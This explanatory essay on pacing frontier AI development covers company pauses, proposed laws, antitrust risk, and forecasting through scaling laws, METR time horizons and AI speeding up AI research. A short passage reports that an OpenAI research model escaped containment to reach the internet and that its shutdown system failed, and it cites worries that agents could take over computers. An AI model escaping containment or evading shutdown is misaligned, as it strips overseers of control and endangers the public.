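The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified capability level is developed, either in one country or internationally.

Developers have to agree on what to limit. If two of them promise not to release a new model before March, both can still train it and use it to build the next one. A limit on training leaves them free to look for methods that make later training more efficient. A limit on research compute targets progress more directly, but it also interferes more with how a company works.

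Each developer then has to check whether the others comply, but a data center training a model looks the same from the street as one answering customers' questions.

A developer also has to lose more than it gains by breaking the agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the loss comes from the rival starting to race again. A government could add fines or forbid sales.

Finally, some developers will be outside the agreement. If American companies stopped for a year and a Chinese company six months behind them didn't, it would catch up after six months. Fudan University makes a similar point about a laboratory that pauses alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer to stop together.

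### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the attack and to early evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in the company's rules. OpenAI released Astra 16 days after announcing the pause.

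The second pause followed another containment failure on September 20, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the system for shutting the model down had also failed. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

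These pauses are useful, but they stop work to fix a specific fault rather than slow development overall. Each lasts as long as the fix requires, regardless of how far safety research has fallen behind. OpenAI alone decided what to stop and when to restart. Outsiders could not verify either, and its rivals kept training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the temporary changes of pace that companies had made by early September a good first step, but he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

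OpenAI has since tried to make its decisions less ad hoc. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. If the evidence is missing, the developer would have to delay the run. How much this slows development depends on who judges the evidence, because a company judging its own has an incentive to approve it.

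At a staff meeting in September, Altman also raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival developers, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI was short of compute at the time and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Pausing training frees chips for paying customers, so a company can have reasons to pause that are unrelated to safety.

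### Anthropic's delay and what it buys

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no accident had prompted the delay. He wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

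*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimates that the six-week pretraining pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and thinks it is slightly too low.

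The estimate comes from the group's computer model of AI progress, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. Many of the model's inputs are uncertain, so the group works with a wide range of possible outcomes and reports the middle one. The delay does little in these simulations because research continues. When the training run finally starts in January, it can use everything Anthropic has learned since November, so much of the lost time comes back. What Anthropic loses is mainly the new model's help with research in the meantime. If that model would make research 6 percent faster than the old one does, having it 42 days late costs about two and a half days of progress. (The 6 percent is only an illustration, not the group's number.)

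Both descriptions of the delay can be right, because Anthropic could lose many customers during six weeks without a new model while the arrival of dangerous AI hardly changes. The estimate covers only the postponed training run, and moving 100 people away from capabilities work could slow Anthropic further.

Another of Anthropic's steps may matter more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Amodei proposes that the law require companies to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate when superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would arrive under such rules. The table shows their results beside Lifland's estimates for two earlier milestones.

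| Waiting period for every new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in Lifland's estimates) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

A repeated wait slows development more than a single delay because it holds back every generation of models, and each generation helps build the next. Research still continues with the best model already in use. In his September essay, Amodei hoped that pacing would provide "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would provide less time than that.

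All of these numbers come from one model, so they can't confirm each other. They also depend on the assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement. A real rule would have to define "significantly more capable", and a developer could try to stay under the limit with many modest upgrades.

Lifland would rather cap the share of compute that companies may use for AI research, which resembles the common rule in Gan's calculations. A cap would avoid having to decide whether a particular model is safe, which experts often disagree about. However, someone would have to check how companies use their chips, and a company could label some of its research as customer service.

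### The call for joint pacing

Most people who want a slowdown want rivals to slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that 1,386 employees of frontier companies have signed since July, describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, which may be one reason so many people signed it.

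Amodei went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that he thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of agents could do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

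Under Amodei's three-step plan, each company would first give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the plan. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which might sell fewer chips if the industry slowed, had spoken out against slowing down two days earlier, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*.

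Embedded evaluators, which Fudenberg and Koh also suggest, would help companies see whether their rivals comply. But the plan left open what the limit would be, and a company that expelled its evaluators would suffer only damage to its reputation. Amodei thinks that damage is greater than people assume. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that rivals soon take more interest in the practice. This "race to the top" probably works better for practices that companies can copy with little sacrifice than for giving up six months of progress.

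### The Accord, the Paris Call and Congress

President Trump dismissed the September calls at first, but on September 29 he signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading companies. ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general.) Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies may hire auditors a month before the standards are ready. None of these terms limits how fast a company may develop AI.

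Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The call doesn't ask for a slowdown, and it couldn't support one because two of the largest American developers and every Chinese developer can ignore it.

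A law could penalize developers that defect. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

| Step | Does it limit speed? | Can anyone enforce it? |
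|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two pauses | Briefly, for some training | No |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | Slightly | No |
| White House Accord | No, it provides for safety teams and audits | No |
| Paris Call | No, it covers testing and incident alerts | No |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Only by blocking dangerous models; sets no binding federal safety standards | Yes, if passed |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Only by requiring approval before release | Yes, if passed |
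| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Yes, if the regulator decides to | Yes, if passed |

Requiring approval before release can delay a product for months, but the developer can keep improving the model and using it for research while it waits. Such a rule could even widen the gap between internal models and those on sale. The US government has already used a similar power. In June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to Parekh.

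The SAFE AI Act may also take effect too late. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, which would be mid-2028 at the earliest even if Congress passed it at once. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI will be able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers at some point in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows it down. If this is roughly right, most of the Act's measures would start after the period they were meant for.

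### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Without a law to slow AI development, companies would have to agree among themselves to do so, which could violate American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. If three bakeries agree to bake less bread, customers pay more, and courts usually treat the agreement as illegal without considering its merits. An agreement to improve products more slowly looks similar, because customers get worse products than they would under competition. Good intentions are a weak defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

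A company may still slow down on its own, as Anthropic did in November. The law applies if it slows down under an agreement with its rivals, but such an agreement is what makes a slowdown bearable for each of them.

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They object that the companies chose to slow down together. They don't object to each company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs ask for a court order and triple damages. If a slowdown made each of 10 million subscriptions worth $1 a month less for a year, the loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million.

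*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Altman replied that OpenAI needn't wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the risk and went ahead.

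The plaintiffs may find it hard to show that the companies agreed on anything definite, since the essay set no limit on the pace of development. Their case is also weaker because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released better models in the two months after the lawsuit, and Anthropic and OpenAI cut the prices of their best models. But the lawsuit can discourage cooperation even if it fails, because a company lawyer who has read the complaint will probably advise against discussing training schedules with a rival.

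Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Their request goes well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. An American waiver wouldn't protect the companies in Europe, where Constantin finds no authority they could ask for one.

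Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but they welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could state, for example, that companies may share accident reports but not launch dates. Guidance is quicker to issue than a law and harder to abuse than a general exemption. A major weakness is that private customers can still sue, because guidance only covers what regulators will tolerate. A statute that binds every company would be a safer way to limit the pace of AI development, because no company would need to make an agreement with a rival.

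### The case against slowing down

One objection is that the leading companies want rules to keep competitors out, which the administration calls "moat-digging." In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and suggest another way to organize safety talks. The suspicion is reasonable. A $10 million audit is a small expense for a company that has just raised $65 billion but a serious one for a start-up with $50 million. Companies legally allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products might also discuss prices.

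A real speed limit would tend to have the opposite effect. If it applies only to the most capable models, it holds back the leaders while followers catch up. The best open-weight models are only months behind, so pausing the leaders for six months could erase most of their lead. The objection is therefore stronger against audits and licenses, which Congress could limit to the largest developers, than against a speed limit.

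Some critics also ask why the industry wants the US government to stop work that companies could stop themselves. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) says that this criticism and the charge that the open letter's signers are naive about China both have merit. The signers cite competitive pressure. Anthropic's delay shows that a company can act alone, but the estimate of two to three days suggests that it may not be able to do much.

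The fear of losing to China is harder to answer. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and he rejects a complete stop partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Anthropic has described a future in which Chinese companies overtake American ones with the help of American chips, and governments use the best models for repression. It proposes keeping those chips out of China, which would give American companies more room to slow down. But slowing down uses up the lead, and 6 to 12 months isn't enough if making advanced AI safe takes two years.

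Lifland thinks it will take many years, so he wants an agreement with China. He would have the United States pause first to show that it is serious, then negotiate. If negotiations failed, it would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications.

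The success of such a treaty would depend on verification. Anthropic has pointed to the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Inspectors could count missiles, and they could find a data center that uses as much power as a city, but a new training method would leave nothing for them to photograph. The two governments have so far got no further than a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

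If all goes well, a delay also postpones AI's benefits. Amodei says he wants AI to advance medicine quickly because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Suppose a year's delay means that two million people die whom better medicine would have saved. The delay would still save more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people by more than 0.2 percentage points. People who think the danger is tiny, or that researchers would waste the year and make the same mistakes later, will reasonably oppose a delay.

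David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, objects more to bureaucracy than to lost time. He accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driver's licenses. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) replies that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Aviation is one example, since few people would fly if airlines tested new planes on passengers. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) argues that careful progress is faster in the end. One bad accident could turn the public against AI for a decade, as happened with nuclear power in several countries, and patients would then wait much longer than a year.

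## How well the next generation of models can be predicted

A law that limits the pace of AI development helps only if it takes effect before dangerous models arrive, so lawmakers need some idea of what the next models will do and when. Forecasters often mix four questions: when a model will come out, how it will score on tests, what it will do in real work, and which company will have it first. They can get one of these right and the others wrong. In the summer of 2026, someone might have correctly guessed that OpenAI's next large model would arrive in September and score about as well as Anthropic's best, and still have been surprised when the model failed all of Epoch AI's office tasks.

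Release dates are hard to predict because a company can change its plans in a day, as Amodei did when he postponed Anthropic's next training run. The order of release is even harder to predict because the leading companies are so close together. If a forecaster's predicted dates are typically off by 30 days and she expects one company to launch a week before another, that company will come first only about 57 percent of the time. Test scores are easier to predict because they tend to change more smoothly.

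### From compute to loss

The most precise forecasts are of loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, then averaging the results. If a model gives "mat" a probability of 50 percent after "the cat sat on the", and "mat" is the next word, its loss for that token is 0.69. At 25 percent the loss is 1.39, and at 100 percent it is 0.

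Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, and his colleagues showed in 2020 that loss falls in a regular way as developers use more compute. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. A common form is:

loss = E + A × C^(−b)

C is the compute used in training. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because some text, such as a stranger's phone number, is unpredictable. The developer finds A and b by training small models and fitting a curve to their losses.

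Suppose E is 0.5, b is 0.1, and a run of 10^22 operations ends with a loss of 1.0. Increasing compute tenfold then multiplies the part of the loss above 0.5 by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79. The costs below use the same chips and rental price as the earlier training example.

| Operations | Cost of the run | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | $12,000 | 1.00 |
| 10^23 | $119,000 | 0.90 |
| 10^24 | $1.2 million | 0.82 |
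| 10^25 | $12 million | 0.75 |
| 10^26 | $119 million | 0.70 |

The three cheapest runs together cost about $1.3 million and are enough to draw the curve, so the developer knows roughly what loss it will get for $119 million. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss this way, using runs with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute, according to its 2023 technical report.

A curve like this holds only while the developer keeps the same methods. Better training data or a better design produces a new, lower curve. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models on part of its own code that it keeps out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. Anyone who extended the earlier trend would have badly underestimated the models of 2026.

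OpenAI's chief scientist, who published the measurements, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use loss, also called log-perplexity, to compare their models and set shared safety standards. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's prediction that "further transformative capabilities" will come when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. At a loss of 0.69, a model gives the correct token an average probability of 50 percent, using the geometric mean.

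An unreleased OpenAI model had reached a loss of 0.732 in November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If the loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, OpenAI will reach Pachocki's range between about February and April 2027. At the old rate, it would take 1.5 to 2.5 years. Pachocki admits that he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be, so even a perfect forecast of the loss wouldn't answer the more important question of what the models will be able to do.

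### Why a predictable loss doesn't give predictable skills

Many useful tasks have a long series of steps that all have to go right. Suppose repairing a program takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish 8 percent of such repairs. At 98 percent per step it finishes 36 percent, and at 99.5 percent it finishes 78 percent. These small improvements per step may hardly show in the average loss, but they turn a model that usually fails at the repair into one that usually succeeds.

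Performance trends can also reverse as models get bigger. OpenAI's GPT-4 report describes a test in which models judge whether a bet was sensible, regardless of whether it paid off. Several earlier models had done worse on it as they got bigger, but GPT-4 got almost everything right. A forecaster who extended the trend from the smaller models would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse than they did.

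Reinforcement learning causes the largest gap between loss and skill. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The table shows the pretraining loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index.

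| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but their scores differed by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

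Over longer periods, models with a lower loss tend to be much better, as the last row suggests, but the same drop in loss doesn't always bring the same gain in capability. According to 机器之心, METR found no comparable acceleration in capability scores when the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall faster in 2026.

One company's loss is also hard to compare with another's. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If one model treats "landlord" as a single token and gives it a probability of 25 percent, its loss is 1.39. If another splits the word into "land" and "lord" and gives each half 50 percent, its average loss per token is 0.69, even though both models predicted the word equally well. The companies also measure loss on different texts. Claude Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 therefore doesn't mean it is three times as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, which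 has a loss of 0.761.

### Extending a trend

Because loss is a poor guide to skills, many forecasters measure skills directly and extend the trend. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the most cited measure, the 50 percent time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate.

To find a model's time horizon, METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do tasks and times them. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This is how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually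 finish much faster. GPT-5's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, its future length is:

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(months ÷ doubling time in months)

Suppose the best model has a horizon of 24 hours. METR's original paper found a doubling time of about 7 months, which would give a horizon of 79 hours after a year, or about two working weeks. With a doubling time of 4 months, it would be 192 hours, or nearly five working weeks. After two years, the two forecasts would be 258 and 1,536 hours, or roughly six weeks and nine months of work.

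METR's revised measurements, from January 2026, suggest that the faster rate is closer to the truth. Since 2024 the horizon has grown about tenfold a year, doubling about every 3.6 months.

The starting point may be even less certain than the growth rate. METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, in February 2026, was 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. With a doubling time of 4 months, the ends of that interval would grow to 48 and 784 hours in a year. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours. GPT-5.3-Codex, released the same month as Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 6.5 hours, so the position of the frontier depended on a single model.

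The range is so wide because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge such a model. Since May 2026 it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to make. If METR wanted 20 tasks of 100 hours each and paid three people $100 an hour to try each one, it would spend $600,000 before testing any AI.

A model with a two-week horizon would fail half of the two-week projects a manager assigned it. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate but only 1 hour and 10 minutes at 80 percent. METR's tasks are also tidier than most office work. It times people who are new to the project, and an employee who already knows the project might do a two-hour task in 30 minutes. Some abilities grow more slowly. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon for tasks that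 models complete without writing out any reasoning has doubled only about once a year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested which kind of curve predicts progress best. Epoch fitted eight curves to the data available at a past date, checked them against the models released over the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated this. On three of four measures, progress had clearly sped up. The best fit was usually a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for models trained to reason, with the second line rising two to three times as fast.

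Several other curves fit nearly as well, including some that rise faster and faster. Curves that agree for six months can differ greatly after three years. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks on which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that developers had not trained their models for that kind of work.

### A forecast from April 2026

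The AECI shows how much a forecast depends on the choice of trend line. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored about 161, well above the earlier trend. Anthropic's data supported at least three guesses about what would follow. The table extends each guess to November 9, the day Claude Fable 5.2 went on sale, according to TrustList.

| Guess in April | Points per year | Forecast for November 9 |
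|---|---|---|
| Mythos was a one-time jump, and progress continues at the old rate | 15.5 | 170 |
| Progress sped up with Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8 | 178 |
| Progress sped up later, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.4 | 201 |

Fable 5.2 scored 179.4, so the middle guess was almost exactly right. But that was hard to know in April, and Claude Opus 4.7, which came out soon after Mythos Preview, landed close to the old trend. (The comparison is also rough, because the score of 161 comes from reading a chart and Anthropic may have changed the tests in its index since.)

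Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AECI scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the earlier rate was 15.5 points a year, the current one is between 23 and 43. Anthropic's best released model would then score between 203 and 223 in November 2027. That range is almost as wide as the gap between GPT-4o and o3, even though it assumes that the rate stays the same.

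### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have often underestimated progress on tests, especially in mathematics. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict the best score that models would reach by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected about 13 percent. The best score was 50 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 later scored 97 percent.

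In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave this a chance of 8.6 percent and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Unlikely events sometimes happen, so a single surprise proves little, but the forecasts of MATH scores had also underestimated progress.

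The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 was a bigger surprise. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers typically estimated that AI would need 27 years to have an even chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. They expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house ten years sooner. A mathematician guided the early part of the work on the Riemann proof, so strictly it might not count as AI's alone. Even so, most of those researchers would surely have been astonished to see it within about three years.

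Other forecasts were too optimistic. In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. That may have been true of some teams at Anthropic by the autumn, but it wasn't true of the software industry. The following month, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. It forecast that coding agents would score 85 percent on a widely used programming test by the middle of 2025, but in early August the best models scored about 75 percent. The project reviewed the scenario in early 2026 and found that measurable progress had been roughly 65 percent as fast as forecast.

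By November 2026, the same scenario looked too slow in at least one respect. METR had found that AI was helping Anthropic develop models about twice as fast, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts that result several months ahead of *AI 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) The scenario team's own review covered many measures in 2025, while METR studied one company's research in 2026, so both judgments could be right.

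GPT-5 disappointed many people when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Around the time of the launch, the odds on the betting site Polymarket that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of the month fell from about 75 percent to below 20 percent, though that market concerned OpenAI's place on one leaderboard, which also depends on rivals. GPT-5 did better on METR's measure of time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes in February 2025. If horizons doubled every 7 months, that would have grown to about 85 minutes by GPT-5's launch, and if they doubled every 4 months, to about 127. GPT-5 reached 137 minutes, slightly above even the faster trend, so people had expected more than the trend implied.

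These cases are too few and too famous to give a reliable error rate, but they suggest that forecasters have underestimated progress on problems whose answers a computer can check, and have expected AI to take over whole jobs sooner than it has. Developers can train a model on a million math problems overnight, but a company that wants to hand its accounting to an agent has to change how its staff work and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

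### Compute and better methods

Outsiders can track compute by counting chips and photographing data centers, but a forecast based on compute alone would miss the ways developers find to get a better model from the same compute, such as choosing training data more carefully. Researchers call these improvements algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that they make training about six times as efficient each year, so a result that takes 6 × 10^25 operations this year would take 10^25 next year. A developer that also doubled its compute would gain as much as one that kept its old methods and used twelve times as much compute.

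According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote in a December 4 post that recent gains in capability have come mostly from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best available, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had usually guessed higher. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run.

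Gains in training efficiency matter for the law as well as for forecasts. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 operations as a threshold for stricter safety duties, and Anthropic has proposed lowering such thresholds to 10^25. But if training becomes six times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today could be matched next year with a sixth as many, which would fall below even the lower threshold.

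Compute still matters, because researchers need it to find better methods. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A forecaster can therefore learn something from the number of chips a company buys, but can't use it to predict when the company's researchers will have their next good idea. The training method behind o1 raised scores by about 15 points with no change in pretraining loss, and few people outside OpenAI knew it was coming.

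### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If models help find better methods, progress could speed up in a way no past trend shows. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

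METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

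The public evidence is less clear. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on how it analyzes the index. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Bot Mutiny reports that this number may be lower because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores indicated, or because its models are less closely tuned to tests than other companies' models.

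dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, found that the data also fit a single large jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate of 15.5 points a year. In that case, part of the apparent acceleration was a one-time gain, and the index would grow by about 25 points a year instead of 29.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) The steps are as follows:

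- Progress comes from compute and from better methods. Suppose compute used to contribute one third and methods two thirds. If total progress doubles while compute grows as before, methods must contribute five thirds, which is 2.5 times as much as they used to.
- Researchers need compute for experiments as well as their own labor. If both matter equally and the compute doesn't change, a 2.5-fold gain requires 2.5 × 2.5, or about 6 times as much labor.
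- Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the present figure has to be higher still. Cotra's guess is about 10.

That would be as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed outside. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. The answer depends heavily on how much labor matters compared with experiments. If labor has twice the weight, the second step requires only 4 times as much labor.

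Staff reports are weak support for such a number. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In an experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20 percent longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards thought the tools had made them faster.

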